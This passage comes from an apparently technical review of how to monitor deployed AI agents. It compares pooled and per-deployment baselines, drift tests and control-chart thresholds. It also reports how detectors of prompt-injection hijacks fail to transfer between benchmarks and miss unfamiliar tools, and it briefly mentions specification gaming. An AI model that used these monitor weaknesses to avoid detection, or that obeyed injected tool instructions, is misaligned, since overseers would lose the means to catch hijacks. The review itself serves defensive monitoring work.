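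Rafael-Palou and colleagues also tested a way to detect drift across several sites without combining their predictions. The monitor checks each site separately, then calculates the share of sites with drift in the same period, so drift at three of the four sites gives 0.75. The F1 score for detecting simultaneous drift was 0.876 with each site's own evaluation data, 0.837 with the adaptive reference and about 0.75 with the other two references. False alarms at individual sites add up in this measure, and with the pooled reference the monitor correctly identified the absence of simultaneous drift only 45% of the time.

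The exact figures are not very reliable. Two sites had only 11 and 14 reference cases, which is very few for estimating a distribution. The standard deviations of the F1 scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, while the gap between the best and worst schemes was about 0.10, so the scheme that was best on average would often not be the best at a given site or for a given kind of drift. Running each simulation 500 times does not fix this, because every run reused the same few hundred patients. Larger batches also gave worse results, although averaging over more cases would be expected to improve them. The researchers think the abrupt drift may explain this, but they did not test that.

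The adaptive scheme looks promising for an operator who lacks evaluation data from each deployment. It had a better F1 score than either the pooled reference or the first batch, and much higher specificity than the pooled reference. But the researchers did not compare it with other adaptive methods, and language-model agents produce logs that are much more complicated than a single probability per patient.

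### Individual baselines and models of a type

A company could also fit one model to each type of deployment, such as one for all support agents. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports results for both individual and type-level models in security monitoring, although its purpose was not to compare them. Canale simulated a technology company with 200 employees, 23 software services and about 415,000 logged events a day, then planted 26 types of attack.

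Each person, device, service, job and container has an individual baseline, which raises an alert when that entity does something for the first time, such as a person using a new device, or when a quantity is far from its past mean. The type-level models are isolation forests, which repeatedly split the data at random and give a high score to any point that takes few splits to separate from the rest. Canale trained one forest for all people, another for all devices, and so on, using hourly summaries of activity. An hour triggers an alert if it scores above 99.5% of the training hours for that type.

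Canale also ran both detectors on two outside collections of logs. CERT is a synthetic record of about 1,000 employees, some of them malicious insiders. LANL contains real logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including attacks by a red team.

| Logs and detector | Attacks found | False positives per day | Attacks found within 10 false positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated company, individual | 56% | 317 | 7% |
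| Simulated company, type | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| CERT, individual | 89% | 291 | 53% |
| CERT, type | 17% | 23 | 13% |
| LANL, individual | 37% | 32,000 | none |
| LANL, type | 34% | 3,700 | none |

The last column is the fairest comparison because it gives both detectors the same number of false alarms. On the CERT logs, the individual baselines found four times as many insiders. They also found more on the simulated company's logs, but neither detector was much use there on its own. Individual baselines did better still on attacks that Canale spread thinly, as groups of three faint anomalies a few hours apart on one person or service. They caught 87% of these groups, compared with 42% for the type-level models, though with hundreds of false positives a day.

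We can't attribute these differences to the choice of baseline alone, because the two detectors also use different techniques and different information. For example, an individual baseline can detect that a person has used a new device, but this may hardly change an hourly count of events. Canale did not try training a separate isolation forest for each person, which might have done better or worse than the shared one.

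A better-controlled test kept the technique the same and made the simulated employees less alike in how active they were. Canale measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone is equally active and approaches 1 when one person does nearly everything. As the coefficient rose from 0.05 to 0.28 and then 0.52, the type-level models caught 34%, 28% and then 16% of attacks. The formula for single sessions predicts this decline, since a wider spread between people makes an unusual hour for one person look ordinary for the type. But the test used only three simulated runs for each setting, and Canale gives no matching figures for the individual baselines alone.

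The default setting made activity unrealistically uniform. Activity had a Gini coefficient of 0.39 in the CERT web logs and 0.70 in the LANL logins. If activity varies as much across AI deployments as it does across people, a single model for all deployments of one type could miss many attacks on the less active ones.

The LANL results show a weakness of individual baselines that the formula does not cover. People at the laboratory constantly logged in to machines they had not used before, so the individual baselines produced almost nine times as many false positives as the type-level models while finding only slightly more attacks. An AI agent that opens new files or visits new websites all day would cause the same problem. An operator of such an agent should be wary of treating every first occurrence as an anomaly, and may get better results by monitoring quantities such as the number of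 sites visited per session.

Canale did not build baselines that compare a person with their team or role, and lists this as a remaining gap. The type-level models are a cruder version, since they group engineers, researchers and sales staff together as "people". The study therefore gives little indication of how well carefully chosen peer groups would work.

A smaller experiment in the same study shows that even one service's own history can be too broad a baseline. Canale's original detectors had missed attacks that copied unusually large amounts of data, so Canale added baselines for how much data each user or service normally moves. Nightly backups raised traffic between sites to about 30 times its daytime level. When a baseline covered all hours, the backups inflated its standard deviation, and the monitor caught only 2 of 14 attacks that copied data between sites. With a separate baseline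 for each hour of the day, it caught 7, and these baselines added no false alarms. Canale wrote them after seeing which attacks the monitor had missed, so they would probably do less well against new attacks.

When Canale's software has fewer than five past observations of a service using a database table at a given hour, it falls back on broader comparisons, first with the service's other hours, then with its use of other tables, and finally with other users of the same table. An operator of AI agents could likewise use the narrowest baseline that has enough data, turning to other deployments only when the agent's own history has too little.

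## Whether a detector learned in one place works in another

A monitor that falls back on other deployments when local history is short depends on what it learned from them also being true locally. Researchers do not appear to have tested this directly for baselines of an AI agent's normal behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers, which learn from labelled attacks as well as normal sessions. Such tests are uncommon even for classifiers. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, found that six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and ran such a test themselves.

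### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues used two collections of agent traces that include attacks in which instructions hidden in a tool's output are meant to hijack the agent. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic traces, all generated by one language model, of agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical tasks. No two of these domains share a tool. The collection includes hijacked sessions, ordinary sessions, failed attacks and "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. AgentDojo's traces are recordings of five commercial models working in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. The researchers used 2,294 hijacked and 392 ordinary traces from AgentDojo. Only 7 of its 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift.

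They trained five kinds of detector. The behaviour model uses ten measures, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies, and ignores which tools the agent called. The combined model adds a count of calls to each tool. The sequence model uses the ten measures and the order in which the agent called the tools. The embedding model converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning. The text model counts words and pairs of words in the whole trace.

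An operator who moves a detector to a new site has no labelled attacks there to tune it on. The researchers therefore used only the training data to set each threshold, choosing the score that flags 80% of the attacks in that data.

They measured how well each detector ranks traces by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked trace scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. It does not depend on the threshold or on how common attacks are.

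| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors did better than chance after the move. At its training threshold, the combined model flagged 22.4% of AgentDojo's ordinary traces and 22.5% of its hijacked ones. When trained on AgentDojo, the same designs could detect its attacks, even on tasks that were not in the training data (last column).

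The text in the traces explains much of this pattern. In AgentDrift, the strongest single sign of a harmless session was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary training traces and 5% of hijacked ones, presumably because the two kinds came from different templates. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' messages occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the ordinary ones. A rule that only searched for those phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998. The text model's near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect real hijacks, and the gap between 0.996 and 0.520 is larger than the improvement an operator would get from training on local data.

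The behaviour model can't read text, but it also learned a quirk of the software that wrote the traces. Its most important measure was the average length of the tools' replies, since long replies in AgentDrift suggested an ordinary session. Even the harmless steps of hijacked sessions had short replies, so the difference probably came from the way the language model wrote them. In AgentDojo the hijacked sessions had slightly longer replies than the ordinary ones, so the same rule made them look more ordinary. The behaviour model's local score of 0.741 may also slightly overstate its ability, because the number of calls alone gives 0.675 on AgentDojo, and the researchers' decision to drop very short runs affected that figure.

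These results show that moving a detector is risky, but they are only indirect evidence about pooled baselines. A baseline learns only from normal sessions, so it could not have memorised the attackers' phrases. However, a baseline built from AgentDrift's normal sessions would probably have treated nearly everything in AgentDojo as abnormal, because more than nine in ten of AgentDojo's calls go to tools that AgentDrift lacks.

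Training on one synthetic benchmark is also a poor approximation of pooling. A pool of a hundred real deployments would contain many models, users and writing styles, so a detector trained on it would be less able to rely on the quirks of any one of them. The two benchmarks also differ in how the attacks work and what counts as a successful attack. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which of the differences caused the failure.

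### A monitor with nothing to transfer

AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor, asks a second language model whether each action serves the user's request. It was not trained on either benchmark, yet its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the second model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The hijacks in AgentDojo can therefore be detected without training on that benchmark, and the trained detectors failed because of what they had learned from AgentDrift.

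AlignmentCheck may have had some advantage here, because Meta had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, it scored 0.856 with Llama and 0.817 with Claude, slightly worse than the combined model trained on AgentDrift. Its input does not include the tools' replies, so it could not have used the attackers' fixed phrases directly.

The monitor still relied on information about what the tools do. Hiding every tool's name lowered the score with Llama on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765. An operator whose in-house tools have names like "proc_17" may get a similar drop, but could probably avoid it by giving the monitor a description of each tool.

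### Unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues measured how familiar a set of test traces is by its tool coverage, the share of its tool calls that go to tools that also appear in the normal training traces. If an agent makes 20 tool calls in a session, 12 to an email tool that appears in the training traces and 8 to a refund tool that does not, the coverage is 60%.

The detectors showed no clear change in AUROC on AgentDrift tasks that were absent from training, as long as the tools stayed the same. To test the effect of new tools, the researchers hid a growing share of tool names at test time and changed nothing else.

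| Tool coverage | Behaviour model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 78% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 23% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

Information about tools helped the combined model when coverage was high, made no real difference near 50%, and made it worse below that. The combined model's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% at full coverage to 65.7% at zero. The sequence model was better than the combined model at full coverage but declined more, with its AUROC falling from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rising from 4.5% to 73.7%. An operator who chose a detector by its score on familiar tools would therefore have chosen the worst one for a site where every tool was new.

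This happens because unfamiliar tools produce inputs that never occurred in training. The combined model has a separate count for each known tool, and all these counts are zero if an agent uses only unknown tools. The model had learned that calls to known tools, on balance, indicate an ordinary session, so their complete absence raised the score. When the researchers held out a whole domain with all its tools, every trace in it had the same amount added to its score, enough to multiply the model's odds of an attack by between five and seven. This did not change the traces' ranking, but it pushed many harmless ones over the threshold.

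The ranking got worse for another reason. The combined model's remaining weights, for the ten behavioural measures, were trained alongside the tool counts and worked less well without them. In all five held-out domains, the combined model ranked traces worse than the behaviour model, which had never used tool counts.

The sequence model represents every unknown tool with the same placeholder, a short list of numbers meant to be learned during training. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so training never gave the placeholder a useful value. In the held-out domains, the placeholder pushed the model's output for harmless traces far towards "attack".

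Dropout reduces the damage by hiding some tools during training, so the model learns to work without them. The combined model also trained on a second copy of the data with all tool counts set to zero. For the sequence model, each tool was replaced with the placeholder 20% of the time. The sequence model's false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC at zero coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794. Dropout did not lower its score on familiar tools, which was 0.943.

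However, dropout cannot give a model information about what an unfamiliar tool is normally used for. In the held-out domains, the combined model with dropout ranked traces almost exactly as the simpler behaviour model did, and the sequence model with dropout still ranked them slightly worse than the behaviour model. Both had learned to work without information about tools, which is useful but makes them no better than a detector that never had it.

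The 50% figure comes from AgentDrift and should not be taken as a general rule. In a similar test that held out one simulated AgentDojo workplace at a time, the combined model did not consistently do worse than the behaviour model.

The underlying problem also applies to statistical baselines. A pooled baseline contains no data on how often an agent should call a tool that no other deployment uses, and companies often write their own tools. A deployment's own history covers nearly all its tools until developers add one. An operator can calculate tool coverage from logs in a few minutes, before deciding whether to start a new agent on a pooled baseline. If coverage is low, the operator could limit the pooled baseline to measures that do not name tools, such as the number of calls, or could replace each name with a category such as "reads data" or "sends a message". Using categories seems promising,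 but somebody has to assign them.

### What local recalibration repairs

A detector can rank traces well at a new site and still have the wrong threshold there. The embedding model is the clearest example because it encodes an unfamiliar tool's name like any other text, instead of using an untrained placeholder. In AgentDrift's held-out domains, its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959. But its threshold was too low for the medical, coding and web domains, where its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, and too high for banking and email, where its sensitivity fell to 35% and 62%.

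AlignmentCheck had no training to transfer, but its results on AgentDojo also depended on which benchmark the researchers used to set its threshold. Setting the threshold on AgentDojo instead of AgentDrift lowered its sensitivity by about 8 percentage points and its false-positive rate by about 6.

One remedy is to reset the threshold with local data. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 traces from each held-out domain, without using their labels, and moved the threshold until the detector flagged the same share of them as it had of familiar traces. For example, if the detector had flagged 5% of familiar traces, the new threshold would be the score that only the top 10 of the 200 local traces reach.

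Recalibration partly fixed the combined model. Its false-positive rate in the held-out domains had been 50% to 72%, and the average fell to between 22% and 31%. That is close to its 19% rate on familiar tools, but still far too high for practical use. The sequence model did worse. In results calculated for a 2% attack rate, it caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, compared with 68% on familiar tools.

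Moving the threshold changes how many traces the monitor flags but not how it ranks them. If hijacked traces are scattered through the ranking, a monitor with a limited number of alerts will miss most of them. The detectors moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo ranked hijacked traces no higher than ordinary ones, so no choice of threshold could have fixed them.

The method also assumes that every site should produce the same share of alerts. A deployment under heavy attack would get a higher threshold, because the attacks would be among the 200 traces. Merkow and colleagues' hospital monitor avoids this by scaling its scores to a trusted local period, provided that period is clean. Both approaches support setting thresholds locally, even when the detector comes from elsewhere.

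### How many of the alerts would be true

Most of the detectors' alerts would be false when attacks are rare, even though their AUROCs look good. On AgentDrift, where it was trained, the combined model has an AUROC of 0.879. In 1,000 sessions with a 2% attack rate, it would raise about 203 alerts, and about 15 of them would be true, a precision of 7.6%. The sequence model would raise only 58 alerts, with a precision of 23.8%.

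Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions a deployment produces. The combined model flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. Moving a detector to a deployment whose routine work looks a bit like an attack, such as one that often sends files to outside addresses, could therefore cut its precision by two thirds, even if the detector and the attackers stayed the same.

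AlignmentCheck's own rule flags a trace if the second model objects to any step. At a 2% attack rate, this gives:

| Second model | Precision on AgentDojo | Precision on AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32.0% | 5.4% |

The monitor was much more precise on AgentDojo with Claude than with Llama because it flagged only 3.8% of ordinary traces, compared with 17.3%. On AgentDrift, it did worse with Claude than with Llama, flagging 31% of harmless traces. The 32% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, because AgentDojo has so few ordinary traces. A good result with one collection of agents did not guarantee a good result with another, even for a monitor that learned from neither.

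At the rate of 2 in 1,000 assumed in earlier examples, precision on AgentDojo would be about 1% with Llama and 4% with Claude. AlignmentCheck may be useful for choosing which sessions to examine further, but in this form it would produce too many alerts for a person to read them all.

### Training on many environments

Some studies have tried to solve the transfer problem by training on more varied data. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that detects whether an agent's trace contains an error and locates the first faulty step. They took successful traces from five domains, altered one step in each, and had a language model continue from the error. The resulting faults are procedural mistakes, not attacks, and include wrong tool settings, pointless loops and continuing after the task is finished.

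A small language model trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web browsing was tested on embodied AI, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. Training on those four domains raised its F1 score for detection on embodied AI from 70.9 to 83.1, almost the same as the 83.8 it reached when the training data also included embodied AI. The ability to identify the faulty step transferred less well. The untrained model identified it correctly in 11% of cases, the model trained on the other four domains in 38%, and the model whose training included embodied AI in 53%. Even if a shared detector can detect a failure, an operator may therefore still need local examples to find out what went wrong.

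The main doubt about this result is that the same method produced the faults in every domain, which can make a detector seem to generalize better than it does. AgentDrift's text model scored at least 0.98 on each held-out domain, although every tool there was new, but only 0.52 on AgentDojo. Evidently, a shared generator had left the same patterns in all five domains. TrajAD has not undergone the harder test of traces from another source, so its success in a new domain may not carry over to a new deployment.

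A more demanding test comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes safety monitors that learned from more than 100,000 synthetic traces covering about 10,000 tools. The researchers tested them on ATBench, a set of 500 traces that shares no tools with the training data but comes from the same software, and on two benchmarks by other groups, R-Judge and ASSE-Safety. These are the accuracies of the smallest monitor and of the language model it started from:

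| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 61.6% | 92.8% |
| R-Judge | 68.4% | 91.8% |
| ASSE-Safety | 60.9% | 80.4% |

The largest improvement was on ATBench, as one would expect if some of what the monitor learned was specific to the software that produced the traces. But accuracy also rose by about 20 percentage points or more on the benchmarks from other groups. This is the best evidence so far that training on a wide range of environments can help a monitor in a new one, and it suggests that the failure on AgentDojo may not be a general rule. The monitors in *AgentDoG* had far more varied training data than the AgentDrift detectors, and they began as language models that could already interpret tool names and user requests. The published results don't show which difference mattered more.

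About half the traces in each test were unsafe. Calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, the smallest monitor's false-positive rate is roughly 10% on ATBench and 15% to 16% on the other two tests. If only 2% of traces were attacks, its precision would be between 9% and 16%.

Similarity between the training data and the new site also matters. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained a language model on traces from two agent environments and tested it on two others. Training it instead on ordinary chats, in which some users asked for help with cyberattacks, produced 75% of the improvement that agent traces did. Training data further removed from the agents' work helped less. This is a modest argument for operators to choose a pool of similar deployments over the largest pool available, although the evidence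 again comes from classifiers.

A classifier trained on varied data can still learn to recognise where the data came from. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of prompts, some malicious and some harmless, and trained classifiers on a language model's activations as it read them. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could get most answers right by recognising a prompt's source. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time.

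The same thing could happen with pooled logs. Suppose a company has 300 agents and all its confirmed hijacks come from the 30 that write code. A classifier trained on the whole pool may learn that coding agents are suspicious and miss a hijacked support agent. A baseline of normal behaviour avoids this particular mistake because it uses no attack labels.

Baselines have a similar advantage when the type of misbehaviour is new. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) trained monitors on 153,581 examples. The monitors got better at detecting the types of misbehaviour in the training data but generalised poorly to others, such as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. But a baseline can flag only behaviour that changes the measures it tracks.

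Operators could adapt Fomin's method to test a pooled baseline on their own logs. They would build the baseline from all deployments except one, score the ordinary sessions of the deployment they left out, and repeat this for each deployment. High false-positive rates would show which agents are too busy for the pooled threshold, and the test needs no labelled attacks. It would not reveal unusually quiet agents, which rarely exceed a pooled threshold even when something is wrong. To find those, operators would also have to stage some attacks in the deployment left out, or at least add a known number of extra calls to its sessions and see how many of the altered sessions the baseline flags.

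## How much history a deployment needs

Leaving out one deployment at a time shows an operator which agents the pooled baseline fits badly. Those agents need their own baselines, and the operator has to decide how long to collect data before trusting them. AWS recommends two to four weeks, because a detector with too little history raises false alarms that make staff distrust the whole system. In that time, though, an agent with 50 sessions a day logs 700 to 1,400 sessions, while an agent with 3 a day logs only 42 to 84.

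Forty-two sessions are usually plenty for estimating the average number of tool calls per session, but far too few for finding a threshold that only one normal session in 1,000 would exceed, unless the operator assumes something about the shape of the distribution or estimates it from other data.

### The average is quick to learn

As the weights in partial pooling imply, a deployment's own mean over n sessions is more accurate than the pool's, on average, once n exceeds the ratio of the within-deployment variance to the between-deployment variance:

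n > s²/t²

In the running example, that happens at the first session, but nearly identical deployments need more than 25 sessions. The busy agent logs that many in a day, and the quiet one takes nine days.

A deployment's own estimate can be more accurate than the pooled one and still be poor. Suppose the operator knows that the standard deviation is 5 calls and sets the threshold 15 calls above the estimated mean. With the true mean, the false-positive rate would be 0.13%. With a mean estimated from one session, the rate averages 1.7%, because the estimate varies as much as the sessions do. The average falls to 0.21% after 10 sessions and 0.16% after 25, so waiting longer would improve it little.

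The standard deviation takes longer to learn. Its typical relative error after n sessions is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is about 10% for 50 sessions and 2% for 1,000. With 50 sessions, a threshold the operator meant to set at three standard deviations could easily end up at 2.7 or 3.3. The false-positive rate would be 0.35% at 2.7 and 0.05% at 3.3, a sevenfold difference between two agents that may behave identically.

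### A threshold that assumes no particular distribution

These rates assume a normal distribution, so a few very long sessions would make them wrong. An operator can avoid assuming any distribution by using the highest value in the deployment's history as the threshold.

The false-positive rate then follows from counting. Take n past sessions and the next one, and suppose that all of them come from the same distribution and do not influence one another. Each of the n + 1 sessions is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds all the others with a probability of 1/(n + 1). To keep the false-positive rate at or below a, the operator needs

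n ≥ 1/a − 1

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means 999 past sessions.

This rate is an average over all the histories the deployment might have had. If its actual history happens to contain few long sessions, the threshold will be too low until somebody resets it. The chance that the true rate is above a is (1 − a)ⁿ, which is 37% at 999 sessions and 10% at 2,302.

| What the operator wants | Sessions | At 50 a day | At 3 a day |
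|---|---|---|---|
| Own mean better than the pool's, running example | 1 | 1 day | 1 day |
| The same, with nearly identical deployments | 26 | 1 day | 9 days |
| False-positive rate of 1 in 100, on average | 99 | 2 days | 33 days |
| False-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, on average | 999 | 20 days | 333 days |
| 1 in 1,000 or better, with 90% confidence | 2,302 | 47 days | 768 days |

The highest value also depends on a single session. If that session was an unnoticed fault with 90 calls, the threshold is useless. The operator can guard against one such session by using the second-highest value instead, but then needs 1,999 sessions to get the same rate.

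AWS's learning period therefore suits the busy agent fairly well, since it passes 999 sessions on day 20. After four weeks, the lowest possible false alert rate for the quiet agent is 1 in 85, or 1.2%. At 3 sessions a day, that is about one false alert a month, which is tolerable. But a company with 300 such agents would get about 11 false alerts a day. If 2 sessions in 1,000 were true anomalies, only about 15% of the alerts would be true, even if the monitor caught every anomaly. So the number of sessions each deployment needs depends partly on how many other deployments the same people have to watch.

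### Why a log holds less information than its length suggests

Sessions from the same day often resemble one another. For example, a slow database may make the agent retry its calls in every session until somebody fixes it. Suppose that a tenth of the within-deployment variance comes from differences between days. The mean of the busy agent's 700 sessions over two weeks is then only as accurate as the mean of 119 independent sessions. More traffic would hardly help, because a mean from 14 days can never be more accurate than one from 140 independent sessions. The quiet agent's 42 sessions are equivalent to 35 independent ones. The busy agent therefore has about 17 times as many sessions but only about three times as much information about its average.

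The counting argument also fails if sessions are correlated, because the next session is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank. On a bad day, dozens of sessions may exceed the threshold together.

Weekly cycles cause a similar shortage. Two weeks contain two Mondays and perhaps no month end. If an agent's work is different on Mondays and the operator gives each weekday its own distribution-free threshold, collecting 999 Monday sessions takes 20 weeks for the busy agent and more than six years for the quiet one. The operator needs much less data to learn only each weekday's mean, subtract it, and set one threshold for what is left, but this assumes that sessions vary around their weekday's mean in the same way all week.

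Monitors also track several measures at once. With 20 independent measures, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of normal sessions trigger at least one alert. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of measures. Each measure then needs a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000, which requires 19,999 sessions, or 400 days for the busy agent. The operator can avoid most of this increase by reducing each session to one score, such as the largest of its 20 distances from the mean in standard deviations, and setting one threshold on that score. The threshold then requires only 999 sessions, plus some earlier ones to calculate the means and standard deviations.

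### Short histories on the factory floor

Engineers have faced the same difficulty with control charts, which track measurements from a production line. The standard chart, which Walter Shewhart proposed in 1924, raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the measurements are normally distributed and the engineer knows the mean and standard deviation exactly, a false alarm occurs on average once in 370 measurements. In practice, the engineer has to estimate both. Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*, point out that many evaluations ignore the variability this adds, which affects how the chart performs.

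In *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, Quesenberry (1992) simulated charts with limits estimated from histories of different lengths. The waits below are counted in measurements.

| Past measurements | Average wait for a false alarm | Standard deviation of that wait | Average wait to detect a shift of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 | 8.7 |
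| 100 | 574 | 1,218 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 388 | 409 | 6.5 |
| Exact values known | 370 | 370 | 6.3 |

A short history can cause more false alarms even though it lengthens the average wait for one. With 50 measurements, the average wait is three times as long as with exact values because a few charts with limits that are much too wide run almost for ever, while many others raise false alarms early. Of the two agents, the one with its threshold at 2.7 standard deviations waits 288 sessions on average for a false alert, and the one at 3.3 waits about 2,070. Their average of about 1,180 is well above the 741 that both would have with the right threshold. Yet together they produce almost 50% more false alerts than they should, because the first agent's extra alerts far outnumber those that the second avoids.

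Quesenberry recommended at least 300 past measurements, and found that estimated limits performed essentially like exact ones only with about 2,000 or more. Engineers often measure items in small batches. For batches of n items, he later recommended about 400/(n − 1) batches, for example 100 batches of five.

According to *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020), these numbers are far too low, because they make charts behave properly on average but still differ widely from one another. Later work on charts for variability often called for several thousand measurements. These differences matter to an operator of AI agents because the staff who look after one deployment have to work with its particular threshold.

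Collecting thousands of sessions is unrealistic for a quiet deployment, so Does and colleagues recommend widening the limits until most charts, say 90%, have a false-alarm rate no worse than the target. For normally distributed sessions, a standard approximation raises the threshold from 3 estimated standard deviations above the mean to about 3.5 with 42 past sessions, 3.4 with 84, and about 3.1 with 700 or more. In the running example, the quiet agent's threshold after two weeks would be about 38 calls instead of 35. It would catch about two thirds of sessions with 20 extra calls, compared with 84% for a threshold based on the exact mean and standard deviation.

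We find this encouraging, because it means that a short history reduces sensitivity only moderately if the distribution is normal. An operator who assumes nothing about the distribution needs 2,302 sessions to get the same guarantee for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Most of the waiting time is therefore due to not knowing how often very long sessions occur. Averaging sessions in batches makes their distribution more nearly normal, but Does and colleagues warn that this happens more slowly than people expect when the data are skewed or have heavy tails.

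The bootstrap is a more general way to find the margin. In Gandy and Kvaløy's *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), the software treats the recorded history as the true distribution and draws many mock histories of the same length from it. For each one, it calculates how far a threshold based on that mock history would be from the right one. It then adjusts the real threshold enough to cover, for example, 90% of these errors. But resampling 50 sessions cannot produce a kind of long session that is absent from those 50. For charts like Shewhart's, Gandy and Kvaløy prefer to draw the mock histories from a fitted distribution.

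Error in the mean matters more if the monitor looks for small, lasting changes. A cumulative-sum chart adds up how far each session exceeds the mean plus an allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If the allowance is 2.5 calls and the mean is estimated at 19 instead of 20, the real allowance is only 1.5 calls in every session, so the total reaches the limit much sooner. In Gandy and Kvaløy's simulation, the average wait for a false alarm varied substantially from chart to chart even with 1,000 past observations. Jones, Champ and Rigdon, in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, studied a related chart that gives recent values more weight. They found that estimating the parameters can cause many more false alarms while also making the chart less sensitive.

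Widening the limits does not fully make up for a short history. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) covers charts that detect changes in variance, and sets their limits so that the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 checks is 25%, whatever the length of the history. A shorter history still makes very early false alarms more likely, and the paper recommends at least 100 past samples of five measurements each. Alarms in the first days after launch may have the most influence on what staff think of a monitor.

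### Small batches of current data

Drift tests need enough current sessions as well as enough past ones. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five tests raise alarms when nothing has changed. The data were about 30,000 records from a standard income dataset, with 14 columns such as age. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same records that served as the reference, so every alarm was false. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each setting five times.

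The population stability index (PSI), a measure common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference:

PSI = sum over bins of (current share − past share) × log(current share / past share)

Singh computed PSI with ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test both check one column at a time, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all columns together. The fifth method trains a classifier to tell the current batch from the reference and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reaches 0.6.

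The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30. In a second experiment, with batches of 200, people's ages rose gradually by up to 20 years over ten days. The last column gives the share of those days with an alarm.

| Test | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | Drift days flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 90% |
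| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |

PSI failed with small batches because its threshold doesn't change with batch size. With ten bins and a very large reference, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the batch size. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, so at least one of 14 columns can easily exceed 0.2. For a batch of 200, it is 0.045. The classifier also has a fixed threshold, and its false alarms also fell as batches grew. The other three tests calculate how likely a difference is to arise by chance, which takes batch size into account.

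The reference had about 30,000 records, so a longer history would not have helped. An agent with 50 sessions a day fills a batch of 200 in four days, but an agent with 3 a day needs 67 days. Borrowing past data from a pool does not shorten this wait, and an operator who runs PSI on the quieter agent every week would get almost only false alarms. A short history makes the problem worse because the reference adds its own sampling noise. If the reference also had only 200 sessions, the average PSI for a batch of 200 would double to 0.09.

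Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms and made the tests less sensitive, but the detailed results do not support either claim. The number of false alarms is the same with and without the correction at every batch size, and the paper gives no detection rates for the corrected tests. A single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, yet the three statistical tests averaged 0.6 at most. The results labelled as uncorrected may already have included a correction. This does not affect the finding about PSI, but the study is not good evidence on how well correction for multiple tests works.

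### Setting the threshold with the wrong sample size

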